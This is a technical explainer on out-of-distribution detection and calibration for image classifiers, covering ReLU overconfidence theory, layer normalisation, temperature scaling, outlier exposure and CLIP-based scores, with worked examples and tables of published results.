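Maximum softmax probability (MSP) still ranked real digits above the noise about 90% of the time, so confidence can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even when it is useless as a probability of being right.

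Outliers also make a classifier's confidence less well calibrated on a mixed stream of images. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the in-distribution images to which it gives 90% confidence. If a quarter of all the images at that confidence are outliers, which it always gets wrong because they belong to none of its classes, its accuracy there falls to 0.75 × 90%, or 67.5%. With 1% outliers it would be 89.1%, and with 50% it would be 45%. The right correction depends on the share of outliers, which a builder can't learn from in-distribution images and which may change over time.

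Rejecting outliers first makes the remaining confidences more trustworthy. If 250 of 1,000 images with 90% confidence are outliers, a detector that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images and 20% of the outliers will accept about 712 in-distribution images and 50 outliers. If it rejects right and wrong predictions on in-distribution images equally often, accuracy among the accepted images is about 84%, much closer to the stated 90% than without the detector.

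### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

High confidence far from the training data is a mathematical consequence of the design of a large family of networks, those that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as long as the last layer before softmax is linear.

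Each ReLU unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication and one addition. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside a region, the logits are

$$z(x)=Vx+a$$

where the matrix V and the vector a are constant. Each row of V belongs to one class.

The theorem concerns what happens when one multiplies an input x by a growing number α. For almost every x, and for any confidence below 100%, some α makes the network at least that confident in one class. The proof has four steps:

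1. The points αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves it can't come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In this last region, the logit of class c is α(v_c · x) + a_c, where v_c is the row of V for that class. Each logit is now a straight line in α.
3. The class with the steepest line eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
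4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 100%.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region. If two classes had the same row, their logits could rise together without limit, and the classes would share the probability. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because an ordinarily trained network would hardly ever violate it. The word "almost" excludes the few directions in which two different rows give the same slope.

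If two classes have logits 2t and −t, where t is the distance from the training data, the logits differ by 3t, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−3t)). The last column gives the confidence when both logits are divided by 10 before softmax.

| t | Lead | Confidence | Confidence after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 99.8% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 15 | 99.99997% | 81.8% |
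| 50 | 150 | 100% to many decimal places | 99.99997% |

Dividing the logits by a constant only makes the overconfidence begin farther from the training data. Declining low-confidence predictions doesn't catch these inputs either, because the model's confidence on them is high. The maximum logit also fails in this example because it rises with t.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which, unlike the classifiers above, become uncertain far from the training data. Their logits are weighted sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a family of neural networks as an important open problem.

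### Limits on pixel values

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but the pixel values of an image run from 0 to 1, so it proves nothing about photographs. It could still apply to sensor readings or other measurements without a fixed range.

Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in valid images. They took random noise images and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median factor was 8.1. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range, and the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. For digits, house numbers and CIFAR-100, that share was at least 98.7%.

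Multiplying uniformly random pixel values by 8.1 pushes about seven eighths of them above the maximum. Cutting those values back to 1 gives a mostly white image with coloured specks, quite like one a faulty camera might send. These were small convolutional networks without large-scale pretraining, so the percentages don't carry over to a large vision transformer.

### What layer normalisation changes

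The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because they aren't piecewise linear. Self-attention multiplies features by weights that depend on those features, and layer normalisation divides features by a number computed from them.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a feature vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned constants. A vision transformer usually applies this step just before the last layer, so the features that reach the last layer can't grow without limit, however extreme the image.

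*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that networks with layer normalisation don't reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, doesn't limit confidence in this way, because at test time it uses averages from the training data instead of the new image's own features.

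The cap on confidence can be too high to matter in practice. The following estimate is an inference from the architecture, not a published theorem. Before the learned constants are applied, a normalised vector with 768 entries has a length of at most √768, or 27.7. If the last-layer weights of two classes, with the learned multipliers included, differ by a vector of length 1, one logit can lead the other by up to 27.7. A lead of 7 is already enough for 99.9% confidence between two classes.

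*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. If the network has at least one layer normalisation anywhere, then for any finite training set its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed bound for every input. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because a network with layer normalisation can also have weights that fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs.

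In their small experiments, networks without layer normalisation were fitted to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, and extended the local trend beyond the data. With layer normalisation, the predictions quickly levelled off. A classifier's logits would presumably level off too, but the resulting confidence could just as easily be 99% as 10%. Neither paper proves that layer normalisation lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

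The theory therefore doesn't predict how vision transformers behave on strange images. That has to be found by experiment, and the unit-test failures described earlier show that it varies with the training recipe and the score. The theory also explains little about near outliers. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has ordinary pixel values and features, and a classifier can be confident about it simply because it resembles a known class.

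### Lowering confidence on far inputs

Hein and colleagues propose training the classifier to be unsure about noise. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images and half of synthetic ones, made from random pixels or from training images with their pixels shuffled, then blurred. For an ordinary image the loss is the usual one. For a noise image Z, it penalises the highest class probability that the classifier gives to any image close to Z:

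$$\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_c\,\log p_c(u)$$

The condition under the first maximum keeps each pixel value of u within 0.3 of the corresponding value in Z. At every training step, an optimisation procedure searches for the u with the highest confidence. A simpler version skips the search and penalises confidence on Z itself.

The table gives the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier after each kind of training.

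| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without the search, small changes to a noise image restored almost full confidence. The method still trains on outliers, but nobody has to collect them because the noise is synthetic. The benefit extended to images of house numbers but not to CIFAR-100, so synthetic noise did not replace near outliers.

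The theorem still applies after this training, but noise images had to be scaled by a median factor of 45.3, instead of 8.1, to reach 99.9% confidence. Once the pixel values were back in the valid range, only 3.4% of the images kept a confidence above 95%, compared with about half for a house-number classifier.

Rashid and colleagues change the network instead. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for outliers, whose logit uses the squares of the features:

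$$z_{K+1}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(x)^2+b,\qquad w_i>0$$

The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so an extra logit that grows with their squares eventually overtakes them. In the two-class example, suppose the network has the single feature t and the extra logit is 0.1t² − 3. At t = 5 the logits are 10, −5 and −0.5, and the first class still has nearly all the probability. The extra logit becomes the largest at about t = 21. At t = 30 the logits are 60, −30 and 87, and the extra class has nearly all the probability.

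The paper proves that, for any network with this extra class, confidence in the original classes can't approach 100% far from the training data. It also proves that in ReLU networks, under the same condition on identical rows, the extra class eventually gets the highest probability for almost every input as it moves away from the data. The proof doesn't establish how far away this happens. To detect outliers closer to the data, the extra class is trained on a separate set of example outliers.

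The second guarantee doesn't extend to a vision transformer with a final layer normalisation. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the normalisation, which keeps the features, and therefore their squares, from growing without limit. The extra class can then rely only on what it learned from its training outliers. The Gaussian-process layer described earlier depends on the features in a similar way.

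### Plex under covariate shift

Large pretrained transformers can be well calibrated on familiar classes. Tran and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of their vision models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the average was below 2.5%. Plex had roughly half the ECE of the same network without Plex's additions. On six other image sets, it lowered the average ECE by about three percentage points. Larger models and pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k also helped.

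Those six sets contain only classes that the classifier knows:

- CIFAR-10H and ImageNet ReaL-H record how people disagree about the labels.
- ImageNet-C has blur, noise and other damage.
- ImageNet-R has drawings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-V2 is a new collection of ordinary photographs.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

Every image has a correct answer, so a confidence above 0% can be right. The three-point improvement is therefore evidence about covariate shift, not about outliers.

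Outlier detection and calibration also improved for different reasons in these experiments. The loss on the pretraining data predicted the AUROC for new classes with a correlation of 0.99. It also predicted most of the other results, but not calibration. Tran and colleagues suggest that calibration isn't tied to predictive performance in the same way. A larger pretrained network that detects outliers better therefore may not give better probabilities.

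On text, the kind of addition affected calibration more than model size did. Plex lowered the ECE by about three points both on familiar data and under shift, and the base-size Plex was better calibrated on average than the large model without additions.

### Temperature scaling on in-distribution images

Temperature scaling is the standard way to recalibrate a trained classifier. It divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to give the best probabilities on labelled images held out from training. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class. The method takes almost no compute and works well on new images from the same source.

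Hekler and colleagues tested the method on six ImageNet classifiers. It reduced ECE from 3.8% to 2.1% for a ViT-B/16 and from 9.4% to 1.6% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Before the method was applied, the older networks were mostly overconfident, while the newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. The study didn't isolate the cause, which could be the pretraining, the architecture or the heavy augmentation in recent training recipes.

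Underconfidence helped under covariate shift. Damage to an image usually reduces a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so calibration gets worse in an overconfident network and better in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points, while that of the newer ones fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

Temperature scaling removes that safety margin. On the two most severe levels of image damage, it worsened EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. It also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, though it improved it on the milder ImageNet-V2. For the ViT and a ResNet-50, it helped on both sets. Whether to use it under shift therefore depends on the network and the severity of the shift.

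The newer networks may lose their advantage when the domain changes. After fine-tuning on skin images, ConvNeXt and BEiT showed the usual rise in calibration error as accuracy fell. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

Results on satellite images are even worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of 16 frozen networks, including two versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They added simulated cloud and other damage to the test images. On two datasets where every network received the same colour channels, ECE on clear images was about 2% both for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under the third level of cloud, it rose to 44% for the networks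 pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 25% for those pretrained on photographs.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could make up for the damage. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet a system that declined low-confidence predictions would have declined almost none. Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of the satellite-pretrained networks moved less under damage but lost just as much task-relevant information. A distance-based score could miss this loss too.

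Classifiers based on the similarity between images and text can instead be underconfident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities from foundation models' raw similarity scores as nearly uniform, and reports that a temperature tuned on labelled images from the source distribution often fails when the distribution shifts.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and camera locations. Classifiers fine-tuned from DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. A separate check indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than the larger size of these models.

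Even for the pretrained classifiers, a few outliers improved the result. The researchers added photographs from Textures to the images used for choosing the temperature, about one for every ten in-distribution images. The same photographs helped with mammograms, X-rays and tissue slides, so they didn't need to resemble the task. They probably helped because outliers favour a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary images often got worse. The test images all belonged to known classes, so the improvement applies to covariate shift, not to confidence on new classes.

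For ensembles, adding the texture photographs often made calibration worse on both ordinary and shifted images. Averaging already lowers confidence when the networks disagree, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. The best results came from fine-tuning several foundation models, fitting each one's temperature on in-distribution images alone, and then averaging their predictions.

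## Training with a few known outliers

Roschewitz and colleagues used texture photographs to choose a single number, the temperature. Outlier exposure trains the network itself on outliers, so that its predictions are less confident on images outside its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this with very large outlier collections in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Fort and colleagues later clearly improved detection with a pretrained vision transformer using only ten outlier images, although those images came from the same classes as the test outliers.

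### The outlier exposure loss

Each training step uses labelled in-distribution images x and outliers x′. With p_c for the probability of class c, y for the correct class and K for the number of classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/K, and λ sets its weight. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 3.08. At 40%, 30% and 30%, the loss is 1.11, barely above the minimum of 1.10, so the penalty falls mainly on confident predictions.

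Hendrycks and colleagues applied this loss to classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. They used validation outliers to choose λ, keeping the effect on accuracy negligible, and settled on 0.5 for images and 1 for text. For CIFAR classifiers, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, and removed the CIFAR images. They still used MSP as the score. The last two columns give the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

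| In-distribution data | AUROC before | AUROC after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The test outliers came from different sources than the training outliers, so these networks had learned to detect more than the kinds of outliers they were trained on. For example, training the house-number classifier with photographs as outliers also improved its detection of emoji. Outlier exposure also improved calibration when the test data included outliers. But these were convolutional networks, most without large-scale pretraining. The CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 73% before exposure, which left much more room for improvement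 than the 96% at which a fine-tuned vision transformer starts.

A common variant adds an extra class and trains the network to assign outliers to it. The highest probability among the K known classes can then fall below 1/K, because the extra class can take all the probability. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers with a "reject" class detected outliers less well than those trained to give outliers equal probabilities across the known classes.

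### Varied outliers that contain no known class

The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, its average AUPR was 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for 30 classes and 85.3% for 50. Cutting the number of tiny web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference.

A network learns little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. When the researchers added noise to in-distribution images to make outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. In text, outlier exposure worked much better after they made the outlier sentences more like the in-distribution ones. Without that step, a network can lower its loss by picking up a superficial cue, such as formatting.

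Giving extra weight to the most difficult outliers during training improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse, so a training set needs some easy outliers too.

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that exposure helps only if the outliers don't overlap with the in-distribution data, which nobody can guarantee. Overlap trains the network to give contradictory outputs for the same kind of image. Suppose a ten-class classifier sees a certain kind of cat photograph equally often as a labelled cat and as an outlier, with λ at 0.5. The loss is then smallest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 70%, instead of the nearly 100% it would otherwise give, so ordinary cats start to look like outliers.

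Removing classes by name doesn't prevent this. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from the full ImageNet collection after removing the ImageNet-1k classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated that about a third of the images from classes outside ImageNet-1k still contain an ImageNet-1k object.

### Few-shot exposure with a vision transformer

Fort and colleagues wanted to know how few outliers a pretrained transformer needs. Their procedure has five steps:

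1. Fine-tune the network on the in-distribution images without any outliers, then freeze it.
2. Compute the features of the in-distribution training images and of the example outliers.
3. Train a small classifier on these features, with K outputs for the known classes and O outputs for the outlier classes.
4. During this training, repeat the outliers so that all classes are about equally common. With N_in in-distribution images and N_out outliers, each outlier appears Γ times as often, where

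$$\Gamma=\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

5. Score a new image by adding up the probabilities of the K known classes.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 in each of its 100 classes. With one outlier from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Γ is also 500 (5,000 × 0.1).

Unlike MSP, the summed score doesn't drop when similar known classes share the probability. If an image gets 45% for camel, 45% for cattle and 10% for the outlier class horse, its MSP is 45%, but its summed score is 90%.

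For the vision transformer, the small classifier is a single linear layer. The table gives its AUROC on the hybrid network from the earlier comparison, with and without fine-tuning on the in-distribution data. The first row uses Mahalanobis distance because the classifier can't be trained without outliers.

| Images per outlier class | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, not fine-tuned |
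|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | not given | 98.5% | not given |
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 97.4% |

On CIFAR-100, training with one image per outlier class raised AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, which cut the gap to a perfect score by about two thirds. With the datasets swapped, one image per class meant 100 outlier images, but they cut the gap by only about 30%.

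Fine-tuning on the known classes improved detection more than adding a few outliers did. With one image per outlier class, the network without fine-tuning reached 88.7%, while the fine-tuned network reached 96.2% without any outliers. Even with ten images per class, the network without fine-tuning scored slightly lower. A builder with limited time should therefore fine-tune before collecting outliers.

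Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment on bacterial DNA, using a small classifier with one hidden layer. AUROC rose from 76.7% to 88.5%, but this required 100 sequences from each of the 60 outlier classes, or 6,000 in all. With one sequence per class, AUROC was between 82% and 84%.

Labeling outliers by class made little difference after fine-tuning. With one DNA sequence per outlier class, putting all outliers in a single class did better than using 60 separate classes (84.4% against 82.2%). With 100 sequences per class, separate classes did better by half a point. On images, labels also made less difference after fine-tuning.

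### What happens with new outlier classes

The main weakness of these results is that the example outliers and the test outliers come from the same classes. The detector trains on one picture from each class, such as a horse, a frog or a ship, and is then tested on other pictures from those classes. The AUROC of 98.7% shows that a classifier with good features can learn ten new categories from one picture each. The test doesn't measure how the detector would handle a class that is in neither dataset, such as giraffes.

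An older result on the same two datasets suggests caution. Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested on different outliers from those used in training, found that a CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10 images detected outliers hardly better than one trained normally. Their network was much weaker than a pretrained transformer, which might generalise better from the same images. Still, CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles were too narrow to teach that classifier to detect outliers in general.

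Training on a narrow set of outliers can even make detection worse. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) studies the detection of anomalies, which are outliers to a single "normal" category. It reports an AUROC of 98% after exposure to a broad set of outliers and 75% after training on a limited selection of the true anomalies. According to *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), the risk is greatest when the training anomalies resemble normal data. Detection then improves for anomalies similar to those in training but can get much worse for different ones.

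Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested training with a single outlier. Each test treated one class as normal and all the others as anomalies, and the training outliers never came from the anomaly classes. On ten ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier averaged an AUROC of 75.5% with the best outlier a search found for each class, and 26.3% with the worst. The search used the test results, so nobody could pick the best image in advance.

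On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random outliers were enough for the classifier to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 91.6%. The classifier needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes, as it does for most image classifiers.

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic test in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using photographs of 26 common skin conditions as in-distribution data and 199 rare conditions as outliers. They split the rare conditions between training, validation and test sets, with no condition in more than one set. Their network has a separate output for each rare condition in the training data, and its loss adds a penalty for confusing a common condition with a rare one. They report that this detected unseen conditions better than the leading methods that use training outliers. Labelling outliers by class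 may therefore help more in this setting than it did in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

Roy and colleagues also give a reason to test on outlier classes that appear in training. A rare condition that a clinic has seen once may well come back, so a test on unseen conditions alone can underestimate how well the detector will do in use. A builder who expects both old and new outliers should run both kinds of test.

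### Exposure compared with no exposure

The fairest way to measure the value of outliers is to train the same network with and without them. Liznerski and colleagues came close to this with CLIP. They first used it without further training, giving it only the name of the normal class, and then fine-tuned it to separate normal images from outliers.

| Test | CLIP, no training | CLIP, trained with outliers |
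|---|---|---|
| 30 ImageNet classes | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Outlier exposure improved detection a lot on handwritten digits, where CLIP alone performed close to chance, but hardly at all where CLIP was already strong. Some of the gain may come from the normal images, because the fine-tuned version also trained on those.

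Recent comparisons use smaller networks. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to recognise healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers came from three other datasets. One version replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Energy fine-tuning trains the network to score in-distribution images above one energy margin and outliers below another.

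| Method | Trained on outliers | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | no | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | no | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
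| Extra outlier class | yes | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The extra class detected outliers almost perfectly, whereas the "reject" class of 2018 did disappointingly. Shah treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it trains on labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning trained on the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so there is little reason to treat the extra class differently.

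The task was also unusually easy for it. Photographs of apple leaves look alike, so a network can reject nearly everything else by learning what a leaf photograph looks like. In an orchard, leaves from other crops or apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease would be harder to detect as outliers, but the test included neither.

Shah's baselines are also weak. None of the methods without outliers uses a distance in feature space, so the table may make outliers look more useful than they are. Changing only the outputs raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%, three points below outlier exposure. This change also beat outlier exposure on FPR95, where lower is better (74.5% against 84.7%).

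Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using the 597 ImageNet classes from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark as outliers. The network trained with exposure was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, and its accuracy on covariate-shifted images was more than 10% lower. Few-shot exposure can avoid this loss because the fine-tuned network stays frozen and the builder can keep its original last layer for classification.

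For driving, where a network labels every pixel and has to mark unknown objects on the road, methods that don't train on outliers have nearly caught up with those that do. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists published results on 60 road scenes, measured by average precision, a version of AUPR. RbA, which trains on outliers, scored 90.3%, and DOoD, which doesn't, scored 89.1%. The paper's own method, which clusters the features of a foundation model without any training, scored only 50.0%. These methods use different networks, so the differences can't be attributed to the outliers alone.

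### Synthetic outliers

Artificial outliers would avoid the work of collecting real ones. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ways to make them. VOS and NPOS create artificial feature vectors near the edge of the known classes. Dream-OOD and FodFoM use image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make pictures that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. People can inspect these pictures, but producing and training on them takes more computation than working with feature vectors.

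Ye and colleagues propose a cheaper source, the backgrounds of the training images. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image before averaging them. Their method applies the last layer to every region separately. If a region gives the correct class a probability below a threshold (10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for ImageNet), the method treats it as background. With z for the feature vector of such a region and μ for a chosen limit, the added loss is the average of

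$$\max(\|z\|-\mu,\,0)$$

The method shortens the feature vectors of backgrounds such as branches and grass, so that a branch contributes less to the score of an unfamiliar bird sitting on it. It reportedly achieved the best results to date on several standard benchmarks, all with convolutional networks. It may not transfer directly to a vision transformer, where self-attention mixes information from the whole image into every patch.

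Synthetic outliers have not always worked as well as real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with images from a generative adversarial network. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised MSP's AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Current generators make far better images, so the gap is probably smaller now. The more lasting problem is that outliers built from the in-distribution data depend on a guess about what that data lacks. For example, features near the edge of the "sea lion" class may not resemble those of a fur seal.

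### Choosing, labelling and renewing an outlier set

A small outlier set is most useful against known problems. For example, if a detector mistakes Galápagos fur seals for sea lions, a few labelled photographs of the fur seals directly address the error. For general protection, adding more classes helps more than adding images of the same class. In Fort and colleagues' main test, going from one image per class to ten gained only 0.8 points.

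Random web photographs are a reasonable source of training outliers for a classifier of everyday objects, but not for a classifier of specialised images. Liznerski and colleagues used them to train detectors of manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws, and reached an AUROC of 66% to 70%, while the best methods for that task score about 99%. Specialised training outliers, like test outliers, should come from the same camera and setting as the in-distribution images. Someone also needs to check that none of them shows a known class, which is feasible for a few hundred images.

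The outlier set should include mild cases. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) used outlier exposure to detect damaged CIFAR-10 images, a form of covariate shift. Training on mild damage gave an average AUROC of 98% on severe damage of the same type. Training on severe damage gave an average of 89% on mild damage, and 65% for the type with the lowest score. Severe damage is easier to detect whatever the training set, but the result shows that training on obvious outliers may not prepare a detector for subtle ones.

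Class labels for the outliers are useful even if the detector uses a single outlier class, because they let a builder divide the set by class. Roy and colleagues divided theirs this way, keeping each patient in a single group and giving the groups similar numbers of conditions and cases and a similar mix of medical risk and skin types. With a small set, a builder can leave out one outlier class at a time, train on the rest and test on the omitted class. If exposure doesn't beat the distance score on the omitted classes, it helps only with outliers the builder already knows.

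Fort and colleagues suggest adding each newly detected outlier to the training data when the model is next retrained. This works well for outliers that recur, but it collects only those the detector already catches. In the earlier example with 1% outliers, about one in 500 accepted images was a missed outlier. Checking accepted images at random would be slow, so it makes sense to start with those just above the threshold and add any errors users report. Once a class enters the training set, the test set needs a new class to replace it.

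## Using the names of outlier classes instead of images

CLIP can compare a picture with a phrase, so a developer who expects horses among the inputs can give it the word "horse" instead of collecting photographs of horses. Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 94.7% this way on their CIFAR-100 task, without any training images. Their vision transformer, fine-tuned on 50,000 images, reached 96%. But they gave CLIP exactly the right outlier names, and most later methods are designed to work without that information.

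### A classifier made from class names

CLIP's image and text networks give similar vectors to a picture and a fitting phrase, so a list of class names is enough to make a classifier:

1. Put each name into a phrase such as "a photo of a camel" and compute its text vector.
2. Compute the image vector of the new picture.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector.
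4. Multiply the similarities by a constant and apply softmax.

The constant is needed because the similarities differ so little. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report similarities of around 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair, and they multiply these values by 100.

To detect outliers, Fort and colleagues add the outlier names to the list and sum the probabilities of the known names. With s_i for the similarity to name i, K known names and O outlier names, the score at a scale of 100 is

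$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{100\,s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+O}e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Suppose the only known classes are camel and cattle, and a photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.26 and 0.22 to them. The logits are 26 and 22, so the classifier is 98% confident that the horse is a camel. If the builder adds the name "horse", and its similarity is 0.29, the known names' share drops to

$$\frac{e^{26}+e^{22}}{e^{26}+e^{22}+e^{29}}\approx 0.05$$

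The table gives Fort and colleagues' results with a small CLIP model.

| Known classes | Outliers | Outlier names added | AUROC without them | AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the ten class names | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | "number" | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | "number" | 96.9% | 99.95% |

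The two 94.7% results are one result, because swapping the known and outlier lists changes every score from S to 1 − S, which leaves the AUROC the same.

The method assumes that the builder knows what the outliers will be. In the first test, CLIP only had to choose among 110 names for each picture, and one of them was always right. Fort and colleagues suggest using the method when a team has no outlier images but knows the names or descriptions of likely outliers. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, object that a list of such names is usually impossible to obtain.

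### Known names only

Ming and colleagues use only the known names. Their score is the highest softmax probability, but they multiply the similarities by 1 instead of 100. At this scale the probabilities are nearly equal, and the score is approximately

$$S(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+s_{\max}-\bar{s}\right)$$

where s_max is the highest similarity and s̄ is the average over the known names. The score therefore measures how far the best name stands out from the others. Suppose two photographs both have a highest similarity of 0.26 among 1,000 names, but the average is 0.15 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Their scores are about 0.00111 and 0.00104, so the first looks more in-distribution.

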